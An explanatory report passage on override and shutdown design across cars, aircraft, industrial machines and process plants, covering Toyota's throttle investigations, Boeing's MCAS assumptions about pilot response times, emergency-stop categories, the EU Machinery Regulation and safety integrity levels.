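These results also show why a stopping test was not enough. A car that normally stops from 100 km/h in 45 metres would need about 61 to 77 metres with the throttle open and no override. Over most of that range, good brakes would still let it pass the 73.5-metre test without an override, a loophole that the equipment requirement closed.

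### What NASA found in Toyota's electronics

A trapped pedal is a mechanical problem, but many owners suspected the electronics because Toyota had replaced the cable between pedal and throttle with sensors, a computer and a motor. NHTSA asked NASA to investigate, and NASA's engineers focused on the 2005 Camry. They examined more than 280,000 lines of software and tested six vehicles bought from owners who had complained.

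NASA found no electronic fault that had caused a large unintended throttle opening, but it identified two ways such an opening could theoretically happen without leaving a fault code. In one, two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors would together produce the same signals as a driver pressing the accelerator. In the other, the main processor would wrongly open the throttle and a separate monitoring chip would fail to detect the error.

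In one owner's pedal, a *tin whisker*, a hair-thin crystal that can grow from tin plating, had connected the outputs of the two pedal sensors, creating half of the first combination. If the connection formed while the car was moving, the computer detected it and entered a limp-home mode, which restricted the throttle and closed it whenever the driver braked. If the driver restarted the car after the connection formed and then pressed the accelerator slowly, the computer did not enter that mode. The engine responded jerkily and could reach full throttle, and the brake did not override it.

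Releasing the accelerator still closed the throttle in every test, so the whisker alone did not make the car run away. A second fault might have done so, and the 2005 Camry's override would then have been unavailable, because it worked only after the computer had detected a fault.

Officials presented these results with different degrees of confidence. NASA's Michael Kirsch said in a Department of Transportation statement that his team had found no evidence of an electronic malfunction causing large unintended accelerations. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further, declaring that no electronic cause existed, "Period," according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. But according to a passage from the NASA report quoted by The Legal Examiner, the system was too complex for anyone to prove that it could not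 cause unintended acceleration, so a lack of proof "does not vindicate the system". Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of Toyota, rightly accused LaHood of turning the findings into an exoneration.

### The Bookout trial

Software experts made a stronger claim in an Oklahoma courtroom in October 2013, where Jean Bookout and the estate of Barbara Schwarz were among the plaintiffs suing Toyota (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). The plaintiffs' expert Michael Barr had spent about 18 months with Toyota's source code. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, present the plaintiffs' side of the case.

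The Camry's main processor ran 24 programs, or *tasks*, at once. Barr told the court that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop a task. One task, which he called Task X, read the accelerator pedal and calculated how far to open the throttle. If Task X stopped, another task would keep holding the throttle at the last calculated position. All five fail-safe modes that NASA had described also ran inside Task X, so they would stop with it.

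In one vehicle test that Barr presented, Task X stopped and the car accelerated for 30 seconds, from a cruise-control setting of 68 mph to more than 90 mph. The monitoring chip could eventually intervene, but only after the driver pressed or released the brake. A driver who was already braking when the task stopped had to lift her foot completely off the pedal before the chip would act, which few drivers in a runaway car would think to do.

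Barr also said that NASA had worked with incorrect information. NASA believed that the processor's memory could detect and correct corrupted bits, but Koopman (2014), another of the plaintiffs' experts, cites trial testimony that the 2005 model's memory could not. NASA also had not received the monitoring chip's code.

The tests show what the car does after a task stops, but not how often tasks stop on the road. Barr conceded that he could not identify with certainty which defect had caused the crash, and argued that a software failure was more likely than the alternatives, partly because the car kept no record that could resolve the question. Toyota has defended its throttle system throughout, and told WardsAuto in 2011 that its design prevented real-world acceleration without a command. The company lost the verdict and then settled, according to the title of a thread on the owners' forum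 PriusChat, *After losing verdict, Toyota settles in sudden acceleration case*.

### An override inside the faulty computer

NASA described a brake that can override the throttle as a "broad defense" against electronic, software and mechanical failures, and NHTSA quoted this in support of its proposal. The proposed rule was narrower, because it defined a conflict as one between the two pedals. If a software fault opened the throttle while the driver's foot was off the accelerator, the computer would detect only the pressed brake pedal and no conflict.

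Barr suggested a check that covers this case. The monitoring chip would compare the brake with the throttle itself and restart the main processor if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He argued that the chip already had the necessary signals and spare capacity, so the check would not have raised the cost of each car.

| Fault | Pedal comparison in the throttle computer | Brake-and-throttle check in a separate chip |
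|---|---|---|
| Floor mat traps the accelerator | Cuts power | Probably helps only briefly, since the restarted computer reads the same trapped pedal |
| Sensors falsely report a pressed accelerator | Cuts power, if the computer accepts the signal as a real press | Probably helps only briefly, for the same reason |
| Software opens the throttle with the accelerator released | Detects no conflict | Restarts the computer |
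| The task that runs the override has stopped | Does nothing | Restarts the computer |
| The brake signal has failed | Does nothing | Does nothing if it uses the same signal |

An override in the throttle computer therefore works well against the fault that investigators found near San Diego, but poorly against a failure of the computer itself. A car can have both checks, which cover different faults. The brakes remain a last resort in either case, since NASA found no electrical failure in the throttle system that affected them. Losing vacuum assistance thus matters most when the override has also failed.

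### Why NHTSA withdrew the rule

NHTSA dropped the proposal in May 2019. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019), the agency reported that manufacturers had voluntarily fitted an override to every model-year 2018 light vehicle on sale in the United States. It did not expect any manufacturer to remove the override, so it saw no safety need for a requirement, and the carmakers' trade association agreed.

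The proposal had also included new tests of what an electronic throttle does when a wire or connector comes loose. NHTSA abandoned these tests because it had no evidence that loose connections were a danger in electronic systems, and it did not yet know how to write an objective test for more complex failures. The proposal never covered faults inside the control module, the kind that Barr described.

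During the consultation, a few members of the public had objected that an override was the wrong answer if electronics were to blame. The withdrawal did not resolve that objection, because it left the electronics without new rules too. It also left the override without a minimum standard. Insurance Journal pointed out that NHTSA would set no braking distance for these systems. A manufacturer could lengthen the delay or raise the speed at which the override engages without breaking a rule on overrides. NHTSA's reasoning is sound on whether cars have the feature but weaker on how well it has to work. The agency said it would keep monitoring throttle systems and might regulate them later if safety required it.

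### Pressing the wrong pedal

The override cannot help a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake. The car receives only the accelerator command, so there is no conflict to resolve. A system that prevented the resulting crash would have to act against that command.

Giving the brake priority does not help a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake, which may limit the benefit considerably. NHTSA found 9,701 complaints of unintended acceleration, across all manufacturers, between January 2000 and March 2010. It could establish the starting speed in 5,512 of them, and 2,039 of those involved a crash. In 84% of these crashes, the acceleration began below 15 mph. Pedals more often get trapped after a driver overtakes or joins a highway, which suggests that many of the low-speed crashes had some other cause. But owners' complaints are not a random sample, and NASA found that their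 number rose after publicity about Toyota. NASA concluded that pedal errors cause some of these events and that nobody could reliably estimate how many.

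## Disconnect switches and emergency stops

When a driver presses both pedals, the engine computer has to infer whether she wants less power. A disconnect button avoids this ambiguity because its only function is to turn the automation off, whatever has gone wrong. But the operator has to find and reach it in time, and much of the design guidance is about making that easy.

### The button on the control wheel

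American rules require a quick disengagement control for the autopilot on each pilot's control wheel, and another for autothrust on the thrust levers. According to FAA guidance, a pilot should be able to find the autopilot button without looking and press it with a finger or thumb, without changing her grip. She must also be able to press it while her other hand is on the thrust levers. Pressing it should not nudge the wheel, and nearby switches, such as the radio or trim switches, should not get in the way. Designers should also consider a pilot who is holding the wheel against a heavy force and may have to use her other hand.

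When the autopilot disengages, both pilots must get a visual warning and a sound unlike any other in the cockpit, because one of them has to take over immediately. This applies even if a pilot pressed the disconnect button, since the other pilot might not have noticed and the press could have been accidental. Loss of autothrust requires only a caution, a lower level of alert.

### A second way to disconnect

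A disconnect button can stick, so manufacturers must assess what would happen if the autopilot stayed on after a pilot commanded it off. If the assessment shows the need, the aircraft gets a second way to disengage the autopilot. The FAA has accepted three: switching the engagement control to "off", a disengage bar on the autopilot's control panel, and the trim switch on the control wheel. It does not accept circuit breakers. The guidance gives no reason, but one may be that a pilot might have to search for the right breaker among many.

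The first officer at Nagoya tried his trim switch, which did nothing because the autopilot was on. The guidance still permits this design as an alternative to a switch that disengages the autopilot. Disabling the switch avoids a jolt, but disengaging the autopilot seems better, since a pilot who trims against it is already trying to fly the aircraft.

The FAA asks designers to consider whether the backup disconnect is independent of the main button, whether each pilot can reach it, and whether it could have a latent failure, one that nobody notices until they need the backup. Pilots use the main button routinely, so they soon discover a fault in it, but the backup may go unused for months.

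Suppose the main button fails once in 100,000 uses and the backup breaks once in 10,000 flight hours on average. If mechanics test the backup every 1,000 hours, a fault lasts about 500 hours on average before they find it. The backup is therefore broken about 5% of the time, and both fail together about once in 2 million uses. If the crew test it before every two-hour flight, the backup is broken about 0.01% of the time, and both fail together about once in a billion uses. These figures assume that the two share no parts. If both signals pass through a relay that sticks once in a million uses, neither test schedule can bring the failure rate below one in a million.

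### Three ways to stop a machine

On factory machines, the equivalent control is the emergency stop, usually a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. The standard for machines' electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a maker of robot arms, summarizes:

- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 stops the machine under control, then removes power.
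- Category 2 stops the machine under control and keeps the power on.

Category 2 is convenient for a pause in production, but a software error could restart a motor that still has power. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of the international standard for emergency stops, therefore allowed only categories 0 and 1, as does the current edition (ISO, 2015). Removing power can mean switching off an electric motor, disengaging a clutch or blocking the fluid supply to a piston.

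A machine can keep moving after it loses power. A saw blade without a brake might spin for a minute after a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, its motor could slow it in a few seconds. The industrial sensor maker Leuze warns that gravity can pull down an unbraked vertical axis even after the compressed air supply has safely shut down. Without friction, a load falls about 5 cm in the first tenth of a second and 1.2 metres in the first half-second. Vertical axes therefore need brakes that work without power, such as spring-applied brakes that an electric current holds open.

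### A robot arm holding a load

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of the arm brakes as fast as possible in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm along that path.

Suppose an arm is moving a 10 kg part at 1.5 m/s, and its gripper can hold the part against a sideways force of up to 80 N. In a category 0 stop, the brakes take 0.05 seconds to engage and then slow the arm at 15 m/s². In a category 1 stop, the motors start slowing the arm at once, but at only 5 m/s². These figures are invented, and real ones vary with the arm, its load and its speed.

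| | Category 0 | Category 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | 0.15 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Distance travelled | 15 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Sideways force on the grip | 150 newtons | 50 newtons |
| The part | Slips out of the gripper | Stays in the gripper |
| The arm's path | May change | Stays as programmed |

If a worker is standing 20 cm in front of the part, a category 0 stop halts the arm in time, but the part flies out of the gripper at him. In a category 1 stop, the gripper keeps hold of the part, but the part hits him at 0.5 m/s. A lower speed limit would help more than the choice of either stop. At 1 m/s, the arm travels only 10 cm during a category 1 stop, and the part stays in the gripper.

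The gripper must keep holding the part when the power goes off. An electromagnetic gripper would drop the part in either stop category if the emergency stop cut its power. The 2015 standard notes that some auxiliary equipment, such as magnetic chucks and brakes, may have to keep running for this reason.

Category 1 also relies on the arm's controller for another 0.3 seconds, and the controller may be the part that has failed. Universal Robots uses category 0 if the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related controls have a fault. A designer who prefers category 1 can add a separate timer that cuts power after a fixed period, whether or not the arm has stopped. The period should be only slightly longer than a normal stop. With a half-second timer, a faulty controller could keep the arm at full speed for 75 cm before the brakes began to engage.

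### Forcing the contacts open

An emergency stop button is usually part of a circuit that carries current while the machine runs. Pressing the button separates two metal contacts and interrupts the current, which stops the machine. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so this common fault stops the machine unnecessarily instead of leaving it running with a button that doesn't work.

The contacts are harder to protect because a surge of current can weld them together. A spring alone might be too weak to break the weld, or might itself be broken. The 1996 standard therefore called for *positive opening*, in which rigid parts carry the button's movement directly to the contacts, so that pushing the button all the way in forces them apart.

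Once pressed, the button latches in place. The same edition required that the button be unable to latch without sending the stop command. Otherwise, a worker could see a pushed-in button and wrongly believe the machine was safe. Some long machines, such as conveyors, have a rope that workers can pull anywhere along its length. In most applications, the machine also had to stop if the rope broke or came loose.

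### Resetting without restarting

After an emergency stop, the machine must ignore start commands until someone deliberately resets the button. Under the ISO standard, the reset must not start the machine, so restarting takes a separate action. The 1996 edition allowed a reset only at the device and required every pressed button to be reset before the machine could restart.

Suppose a worker presses the button at one end of a conveyor and climbs in to clear a jam. A colleague sees the latched button, assumes someone has forgotten it, and releases it. If the reset restarted the conveyor, it would move with her inside. Because the reset doesn't restart it, he can still check the conveyor before pressing start. IDEC, a switch manufacturer, points out that unintended resets need special attention when several people may enter a danger zone, such as during setup or maintenance. For stop ropes,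 the 1996 standard recommended placing the reset where a person could see the whole rope. Where that was impractical, the instructions were to tell people to inspect the full length of the machine before resetting.

A separate start button helps only if the person who presses it has checked that no one is inside the machine. The 2015 edition therefore states that an emergency stop does not count as a way to prevent unexpected start-up. Someone who works inside the machine also needs a way to lock its power off.

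### Why the button is a backup

The 2015 standard calls the emergency stop a complementary measure and prohibits its use as a substitute for guards or other safety functions. Leuze explains that it ranks below technical safeguards because a person has to trigger it. If the worker near the robot arm takes one second to notice the danger and press the button, the arm travels 1.5 metres before a category 0 stop begins. Someone whose sleeve is caught in a machine may be unable to reach the button. A fence does not have to detect anything, and a light curtain, which detects a person crossing a row of beams, might respond in 0.05 seconds, during which the arm moves 7.5 cm.

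The button is still useful because a person can recognize dangers that the designer did not foresee. The standard requires that people be able to press it safely without first considering the consequences, so the designer has to consider them in advance. The stop must not create new hazards, disable fire suppression or prevent the release of a trapped person. It can also start a protective movement, such as reversing a pair of rollers that have caught someone's hand.

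Each emergency stop button normally stops the whole machine. If stopping every linked machine would cause another hazard or disrupt production unnecessarily, the designer can divide the machines into zones. People must then be able to tell which zone each button controls, or they may stop the wrong zone.

### When nobody can simply stop

In flight, a pilot needs to think before pressing the disconnect button, because it hands control to the pilot instead of stopping the aircraft. As at Nagoya, the result depends on the aircraft's condition and the pilot's readiness as well as on the switch.

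A car in traffic has the same problem on a shorter timescale. Suppose a lane-keeping system is steering through a 500-metre bend at 108 km/h, with 0.85 metres between the car and the line. If the system switches off and the wheels straighten at once, the car drifts 0.9 × t² metres after t seconds and crosses the line in just under one second. If the steering angle instead fades to zero over three seconds, the drift is 0.1 × t³ metres, and the driver has about two seconds before the car crosses the line.

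A gradual handover is suitable when the system withdraws on its own, for example because its camera has lost the lane markings, since the driver may not be ready to take over. It is less suitable when the driver presses the disconnect button, because she may be reacting to a steering fault that would continue during the handover. A designer can make the button disconnect the system immediately and use a gradual handover when the system withdraws on its own.

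Stopping the car may be safe on an empty road but not in the fast lane of a busy motorway. The car may have to keep steering until the driver takes over or it reaches a safe place to stop, so the limits on its authority also matter during the handover.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) turns many of these stop rules into law for machines sold in the EU. It excludes road vehicles, aircraft, ships and trains, but not the machinery mounted on some of them, so many of the machines it covers can reach a safe state by stopping. It defines machinery as having at least one moving part, which leaves out an AI agent that only handles money or accounts.

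Every machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and this control must have priority over the start controls. After the stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to the actuators concerned. If production requires the power to stay on, as in a category 2 stop, the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition. Machines also need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, unless they are hand-held or hand-guided or an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A power cut or lost network connection must not prevent a machine from stopping after someone has given the command. For maintenance, machines need isolators that disconnect all energy sources, and these must be lockable if reconnection could endanger someone.

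The regulation has further requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Its list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", but its list of safety components mentions machine learning as a way to produce such behaviour. For these machines:

- the control system may not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space
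- software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year
- it must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety.

The limit on task and space is an authority cap. A rule for all machines supports it by prohibiting both the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot could therefore learn a shorter route between two points but could not raise its own speed limit if that would endanger people.

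The requirement for correction "at all times" is close to a guaranteed override but much less precise than the 50-newton limit for steering. It does not specify who must be able to correct the machine, how quickly, or whether stopping it is enough. The word "correct" suggests more than stopping the machine, such as being able to undo a harmful change in what it has learned, though a manufacturer might argue that an emergency stop satisfies the requirement.

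Manufacturers must also assess hazards from the ways they expect a machine's behaviour to evolve after sale. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing the Machinery Directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the 2026 changes. The amending law that made those changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law addressed an overlap between the machinery rules and the EU's AI Act, both of which would have covered machines that use AI.

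The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, exempts machinery from most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organization concerned with occupational risks, therefore thinks manufacturers should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The existing clauses on self-evolving machines may apply for about 18 months before the additional AI requirements do.

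## How long people take to notice a fault and respond

A disconnect button works only if someone presses it in time. Designers of automation therefore have to estimate how long a person will take to notice a fault, decide what to do and start doing it. If the estimate is too short, the automation may have done more than the person can undo by the time they respond.

### How long a test pilot has to wait

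A test pilot checking the effects of an autopilot fault knows that it is coming and could correct it almost at once, so FAA guidance has the test pilot wait before responding. The *recognition time* ends when a pilot flying without a view outside would realize the need to act. The *reaction time* runs from then until the test pilot starts to recover. The FAA uses a shorter reaction time for phases of flight in which it assumes pilots are more attentive.

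| Phase of flight | Recognition, usual minimum (seconds) | Reaction (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Manoeuvring | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Approach | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Last part of the landing, such as below 80 feet | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A few seconds' delay matters because the height lost grows with the square of the delay. Suppose a fault accelerates an aircraft downwards at 0.3 g and the pilot then recovers at 0.5 g. The aircraft loses about 9 metres if she starts to recover after 2 seconds, 38 metres after 4 seconds and 151 metres after 8 seconds.

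Reactions to slow faults are harder to time. If an autopilot fault makes the aircraft drift gradually sideways in cruise, the crew may not notice for a long while. Under the guidance, the reaction time for these faults starts when a sign appears, such as an altitude alert or a set deviation on the instruments, however long that takes.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's times. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Pilots may watch today's more reliable autopilots less closely. The panel cited FAA studies in which general aviation pilots, who mostly fly small private aircraft, took many seconds and sometimes many minutes to recognize and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study also found that working airline pilots took much longer than the guidance allows, even for events they expected.

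The panel also objected to how manufacturers use the figures. The guidance tells test pilots how long to wait, but manufacturers seem to treat it as a prediction of how airline pilots will behave. Manufacturers must justify a recognition time of less than one second, but they don't have to show that one second is long enough.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's safety case for MCAS relied on the four-second total. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four further assumptions, which Boeing used for flight controls on all its models:

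- Pilots readily recognize an unwanted control movement and can counter it by using the controls normally, without a special procedure.
- Countering it does not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve a heavy control force, for example by re-trimming.
- Trained crews follow the emergency procedures they have memorized.

The third assumption came from the FAA's flight test guide, in which the agency did not expect such forces to last for any significant time. Boeing was therefore following official guidance that also applied to other manufacturers.

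Boeing also expected pilots to recognize continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer, an emergency whose procedure includes using the cutout switches. But MCAS trimmed in separate bursts. The FAA later approved a new checklist description of the emergency that also covers stabilizer movement inappropriate for the flight conditions.

Boeing tested the pilots' response in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column get heavier. Boeing did not simulate a faulty vane, which might trigger MCAS, so the pilots did not get the other warnings that a faulty vane produces. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to MCAS, whatever had triggered it. That would be a reasonable way to study one hazard on its own, but a crew with a broken vane would have to deal with MCAS and the other warnings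 together.

### What the crews faced

On both accident flights, and on the Lion Air flight before the first crash, the stick shaker started at about the time of take-off. The crews also received alerts that the captain's and first officer's instruments were showing different airspeeds and altitudes. Once MCAS activated, the pilots had to pull back harder to keep climbing.

On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the first MCAS command lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it ended. He therefore responded about 12 seconds after the stabilizer started to move, whereas the guidance allows four. By then the stabilizer had moved about 2.4 degrees, compared with the 1.08 degrees it moves in four seconds. He reversed only part of this movement. He fully countered the second command, but the aircraft was still out of trim.

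The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the procedure required. This stopped MCAS but also cut off the electric trim, so the crew could move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand. The Joint Authorities panel noted that the force needed to turn the wheel rises with speed and with the size of the trim error. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had switched the power back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later.

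The crew was right to use the cutout switches but did so out of order. The panel recommended that the FAA make sure the procedure sufficiently emphasizes using electric trim to correct the aircraft first. A designer who assumes a prompt response must also consider whether a hurried crew will perform the steps in the right order.

The earlier Lion Air crew survived, but they did not respond as Boeing had assumed either. The captain used the cutout switches only after several activations. He then restored power, found that the problem came back, and cut the power again. The crew went through three checklists.

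Several simultaneous alerts can delay the response to the most important one. Suppose five indications appear together, and a crew checks them in random order, taking two seconds to understand each. The crew will spend an average of four seconds, and at most eight, on other indications before reaching the one for the stabilizer. This assumes that no alert misleads the crew, but the usual response to a stick shaker is to lower the nose, which MCAS was already lowering too far.

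American rules already required alerts to be understandable when several appear at once. But according to the NTSB, FAA guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots and gave no clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told reporters those assumptions differed from what the crews experienced.

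The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert a fault could produce, on the MAX and on other airliners. It also recommended better methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and diagnostic tools to help crews identify the most important failure. By November 2020, the FAA had reviewed the MAX in this way but was still planning how to assess other aircraft. It said it would consider the recommendations on methods and tools as part of a wider research plan.

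### Why the average is the wrong design figure

A designer who replaces an assumed response time with a measured average can still leave many people without enough time. Suppose a partly automated car asks its driver to take over. In this invented example, half of attentive drivers respond within 3 seconds, and the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If the natural logarithm of the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, the share of drivers who miss a deadline of t seconds is

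1 − Φ(ln(t ÷ 3) ÷ 0.5)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The average response takes 3.4 seconds. The last column of the table shows what happens if one driver in ten is distracted and distracted drivers take twice as long.

| Deadline (seconds) | Miss it, all attentive | Miss it, one in ten distracted |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 40% | 45% |
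| 4 | 28% | 33% |
| 6 | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 14 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

If the designer sets the deadline at the average response time, 40% of attentive drivers miss it. The average also barely reflects the effect of distracted drivers. Including them raises it by only a tenth, to about 3.7 seconds, but doubles the share of drivers who miss an 8-second deadline and multiplies the share who miss a 14-second deadline by about five.

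A designer who uses both the average and the standard deviation still underestimates how many drivers respond slowly if they assume a bell curve. The attentive drivers' times have a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds. A bell curve with the same average and spread predicts that about 1 driver in 7,000 will take longer than 10 seconds, but the true share is 1 in 125.

Designers should instead decide what share of people may miss the deadline, then calculate how much time to allow. If at most 1 in 1,000 attentive drivers may miss it, the car has to stay safe for about 14 seconds, during which it travels 420 metres at 108 km/h. The gradual steering handover described earlier gave the driver about two seconds in a bend, and 79% of attentive drivers would take longer than that. A gradual handover can help a driver whose hands are already on the wheel, but otherwise the car must keep steering. The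 same calculation applies to a person who has to stop an AI agent before it completes a harmful action.

Small tests provide little information about the slowest responses. To check the revised MAX, Boeing and the FAA watched four airline crews each deal with at least four of seven simulated fault scenarios, including a broken vane on take-off and wrong trim commands from a computer. Nobody told the crews what to do, which made the tests more realistic than the original ones.

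These tests were suitable for finding confusing features, but not for estimating how often crews would respond too late. If 5% of crews would fail in a particular scenario, four crews would all pass it 81% of the time. It would take about 300 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of crews would fail.

### What training and better alerts can do

Training can reduce late responses considerably, but it works best where the design already gives people a reasonable amount of time. If training makes every driver in the example 20% faster, the share of attentive drivers who miss an 8-second deadline falls by about two-thirds, from 2.5% to 0.8%. With a 3-second deadline, the share falls by only about a third, from 50% to 33%.

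After testing an early version of the revised MAX software, the FAA decided that pilots needed only ground training. It changed its mind after further software changes and a joint evaluation with regulators from Brazil, Canada and the EU. American airline pilots then had to practise in a simulator before flying the MAX. The exercises included correcting a runaway stabilizer with the manual wheel and responding to a false high angle-of-attack reading on take-off.

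The simulator session gives pilots experience of the faults behind the two crashes, but an expert board advising the FAA noted that it was required only once and did not change recurrent training. The skill may fade, and a pilot in a training session expects something to go wrong. Training for known faults also helps less with a fault nobody has foreseen.

Boeing simplified some of the diagnosis too. Crews now use the unreliable airspeed checklist when they get an alert for disagreement in airspeed or angle of attack. They also use it for an altitude alert if the airspeed alert is showing. They no longer have to work out which alert is the cause and which are its effects.

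Regulators from other countries suggested letting pilots pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stick shaker. The FAA tried this with six of its own pilots in 42 simulator tests. The pilots could reach the breaker, but not with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and doing so took too much attention away from flying. One pilot had to leave his seat. The FAA also found that pulling one of the wrong breakers would silence the shaker but create new hazards that the crew might not notice. It judged that leaving the shaker on was less risky than having pilots pull a breaker, so it left the step out of the procedure. The dedicated switch that Boeing later developed seems a better answer, because a pilot does not have to search for it among similar controls.

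### Removing the deadline

The FAA requires that safe flight after a stabilizer failure must not depend on a prompt emergency procedure, which is stricter than assuming a longer reaction time. The limits on MCAS's authority meet this requirement when MCAS activates by mistake.

For faults inside a flight control computer, such as in a single chip, Boeing instead added the monitor described earlier. The two computers compare stabilizer commands, and one blocks the other's after they have disagreed for a total of one second. In that second, the stabilizer moves only a quarter as far as in the four seconds allowed for a pilot.

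The computer that detects the difference takes over the Speed Trim System, and a separate processor in the other computer blocks the suspect commands. If the suspect computer's autopilot is on, it disconnects with a warning sound and light. The pilots cannot re-engage it, but the other autopilot may still be available.

The computers also test the switches that block the commands at every power-up and after every landing, which reduces the risk that the monitor has failed unnoticed. The monitor does not run in some autopilot modes that already use both computers, or during certain automatic landings and go-arounds.

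The monitor measures the disagreement with a counter that goes down as well as up, so brief differences do not trigger it. This can also make an intermittent fault take longer to detect. If the counter rises and falls at the same rate and a fault is present 60% of the time, the count grows by 0.2 seconds every second and takes five seconds to reach the one-second limit. The stabilizer could move the wrong way for three of those seconds, a total of 0.81 degrees. A fault present less than half the time might never reach the limit. Making the counter fall more slowly would catch more of these faults but cause more false alarms.

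With only two computers, the monitor cannot always identify which one is faulty, and the faulty one might block the healthy one. This matters less than it would for an essential function, because the pilots can still move the stabilizer themselves.

The monitor would not have prevented either crash, because both computers would have calculated the same MCAS command from the same false vane reading. They also run the same software, so a mistake in its design could make both wrong in the same way.

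## Independent systems that can shut the process down

According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, software faults shared by identical computers are also the nuclear industry's main concern about common-cause failure in digital controls. The established defence is to use systems of different designs.

Chemical plants apply this idea in a *protection system*, which is separate from normal control and whose only task is to detect danger and bring the process to a safe state. Because it doesn't have to run the plant well, it can be much simpler than the control system, which may combine dozens of measurements to keep quality high and energy use low. A protection system may compare just one pressure with one limit, so engineers can test it very thoroughly. It also has its own sensors, logic and actuators, so it can still work when the control system has failed.

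### From pressure sensor to shut-off valve

Engineers call each task of a protection system a *safety instrumented function*. The manufacturer PR electronics divides it into a sensor, a *logic solver* that determines whether to act, and a *final element*, such as a valve, that acts.

In an invented example, a reactor normally runs at 6 bar, and its vessel can safely hold 15. The control system measures the pressure and adjusts a valve in the feed pipe. If its sensor sticks at a low reading, it opens the valve fully and the pressure rises by 0.5 bar per second. The safety function then stops the feed:

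1. A second pressure sensor, with its own connection to the vessel, sends its reading to the logic solver.
2. When the reading reaches the trip pressure, the logic solver cuts the current to a small solenoid valve.
3. The solenoid valve releases the compressed air that was holding a large shut-off valve open.
4. A spring closes the shut-off valve, which is in the same pipe as the control valve but separate from it.
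5. The logic solver keeps the shut-off valve closed until someone resets it, even if the pressure falls.

A cut power cable or a loss of compressed air also closes the valve, so these faults cause a spurious trip instead of leaving the reactor unprotected.

Suppose the sensor and logic solver take 1 second to respond and the valve takes 5 seconds to close. The pressure rises by another 3 bar in that time, so the trip pressure can be at most 12 bar. Allowing 1 bar for measurement error lowers that limit to 11 bar. If wear later slows the valve to 12 seconds, the pressure rises by 6.5 bar after the trip and reaches 17.5 bar. A valve that closes fully can still fail to protect the vessel if it closes too slowly, so a test has to time the closure.

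### Safety integrity levels

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants such as refineries. Both grade safety functions by *safety integrity level*, or SIL. For a function that the plant seldom needs, the level depends on the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function will not work when it is needed. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, give the bands:

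| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A safety function can be broken for months without anyone knowing, so technicians run periodic *proof tests* to find hidden faults.

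Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test, and T the time between tests. Just after a test, the chance that the function is broken is zero. It then grows almost steadily, to about λT just before the next test, as long as λT is small. The average is therefore

λ × T ÷ 2

Green and Bell give the example of a function with 1.6 hidden dangerous failures per million hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so yearly testing gives 0.0000016 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0070. Testing every five years gives 0.035. The last column of the table applies their figures to the reactor above, assuming its control system loses control of the pressure once in ten years.

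| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand | Level | Average time between burst vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0070 | SIL 2 | 1,430 years |
| 2 years | 0.014 | SIL 1 | 710 years |
| 5 years | 0.035 | SIL 1 | 290 years |
| 10 years | 0.070 | SIL 1 | 140 years |

Testing the same equipment every five years instead of every year makes a burst vessel five times as likely. The chance that the function is broken also varies around its average, reaching about 7% just before a five-yearly test.

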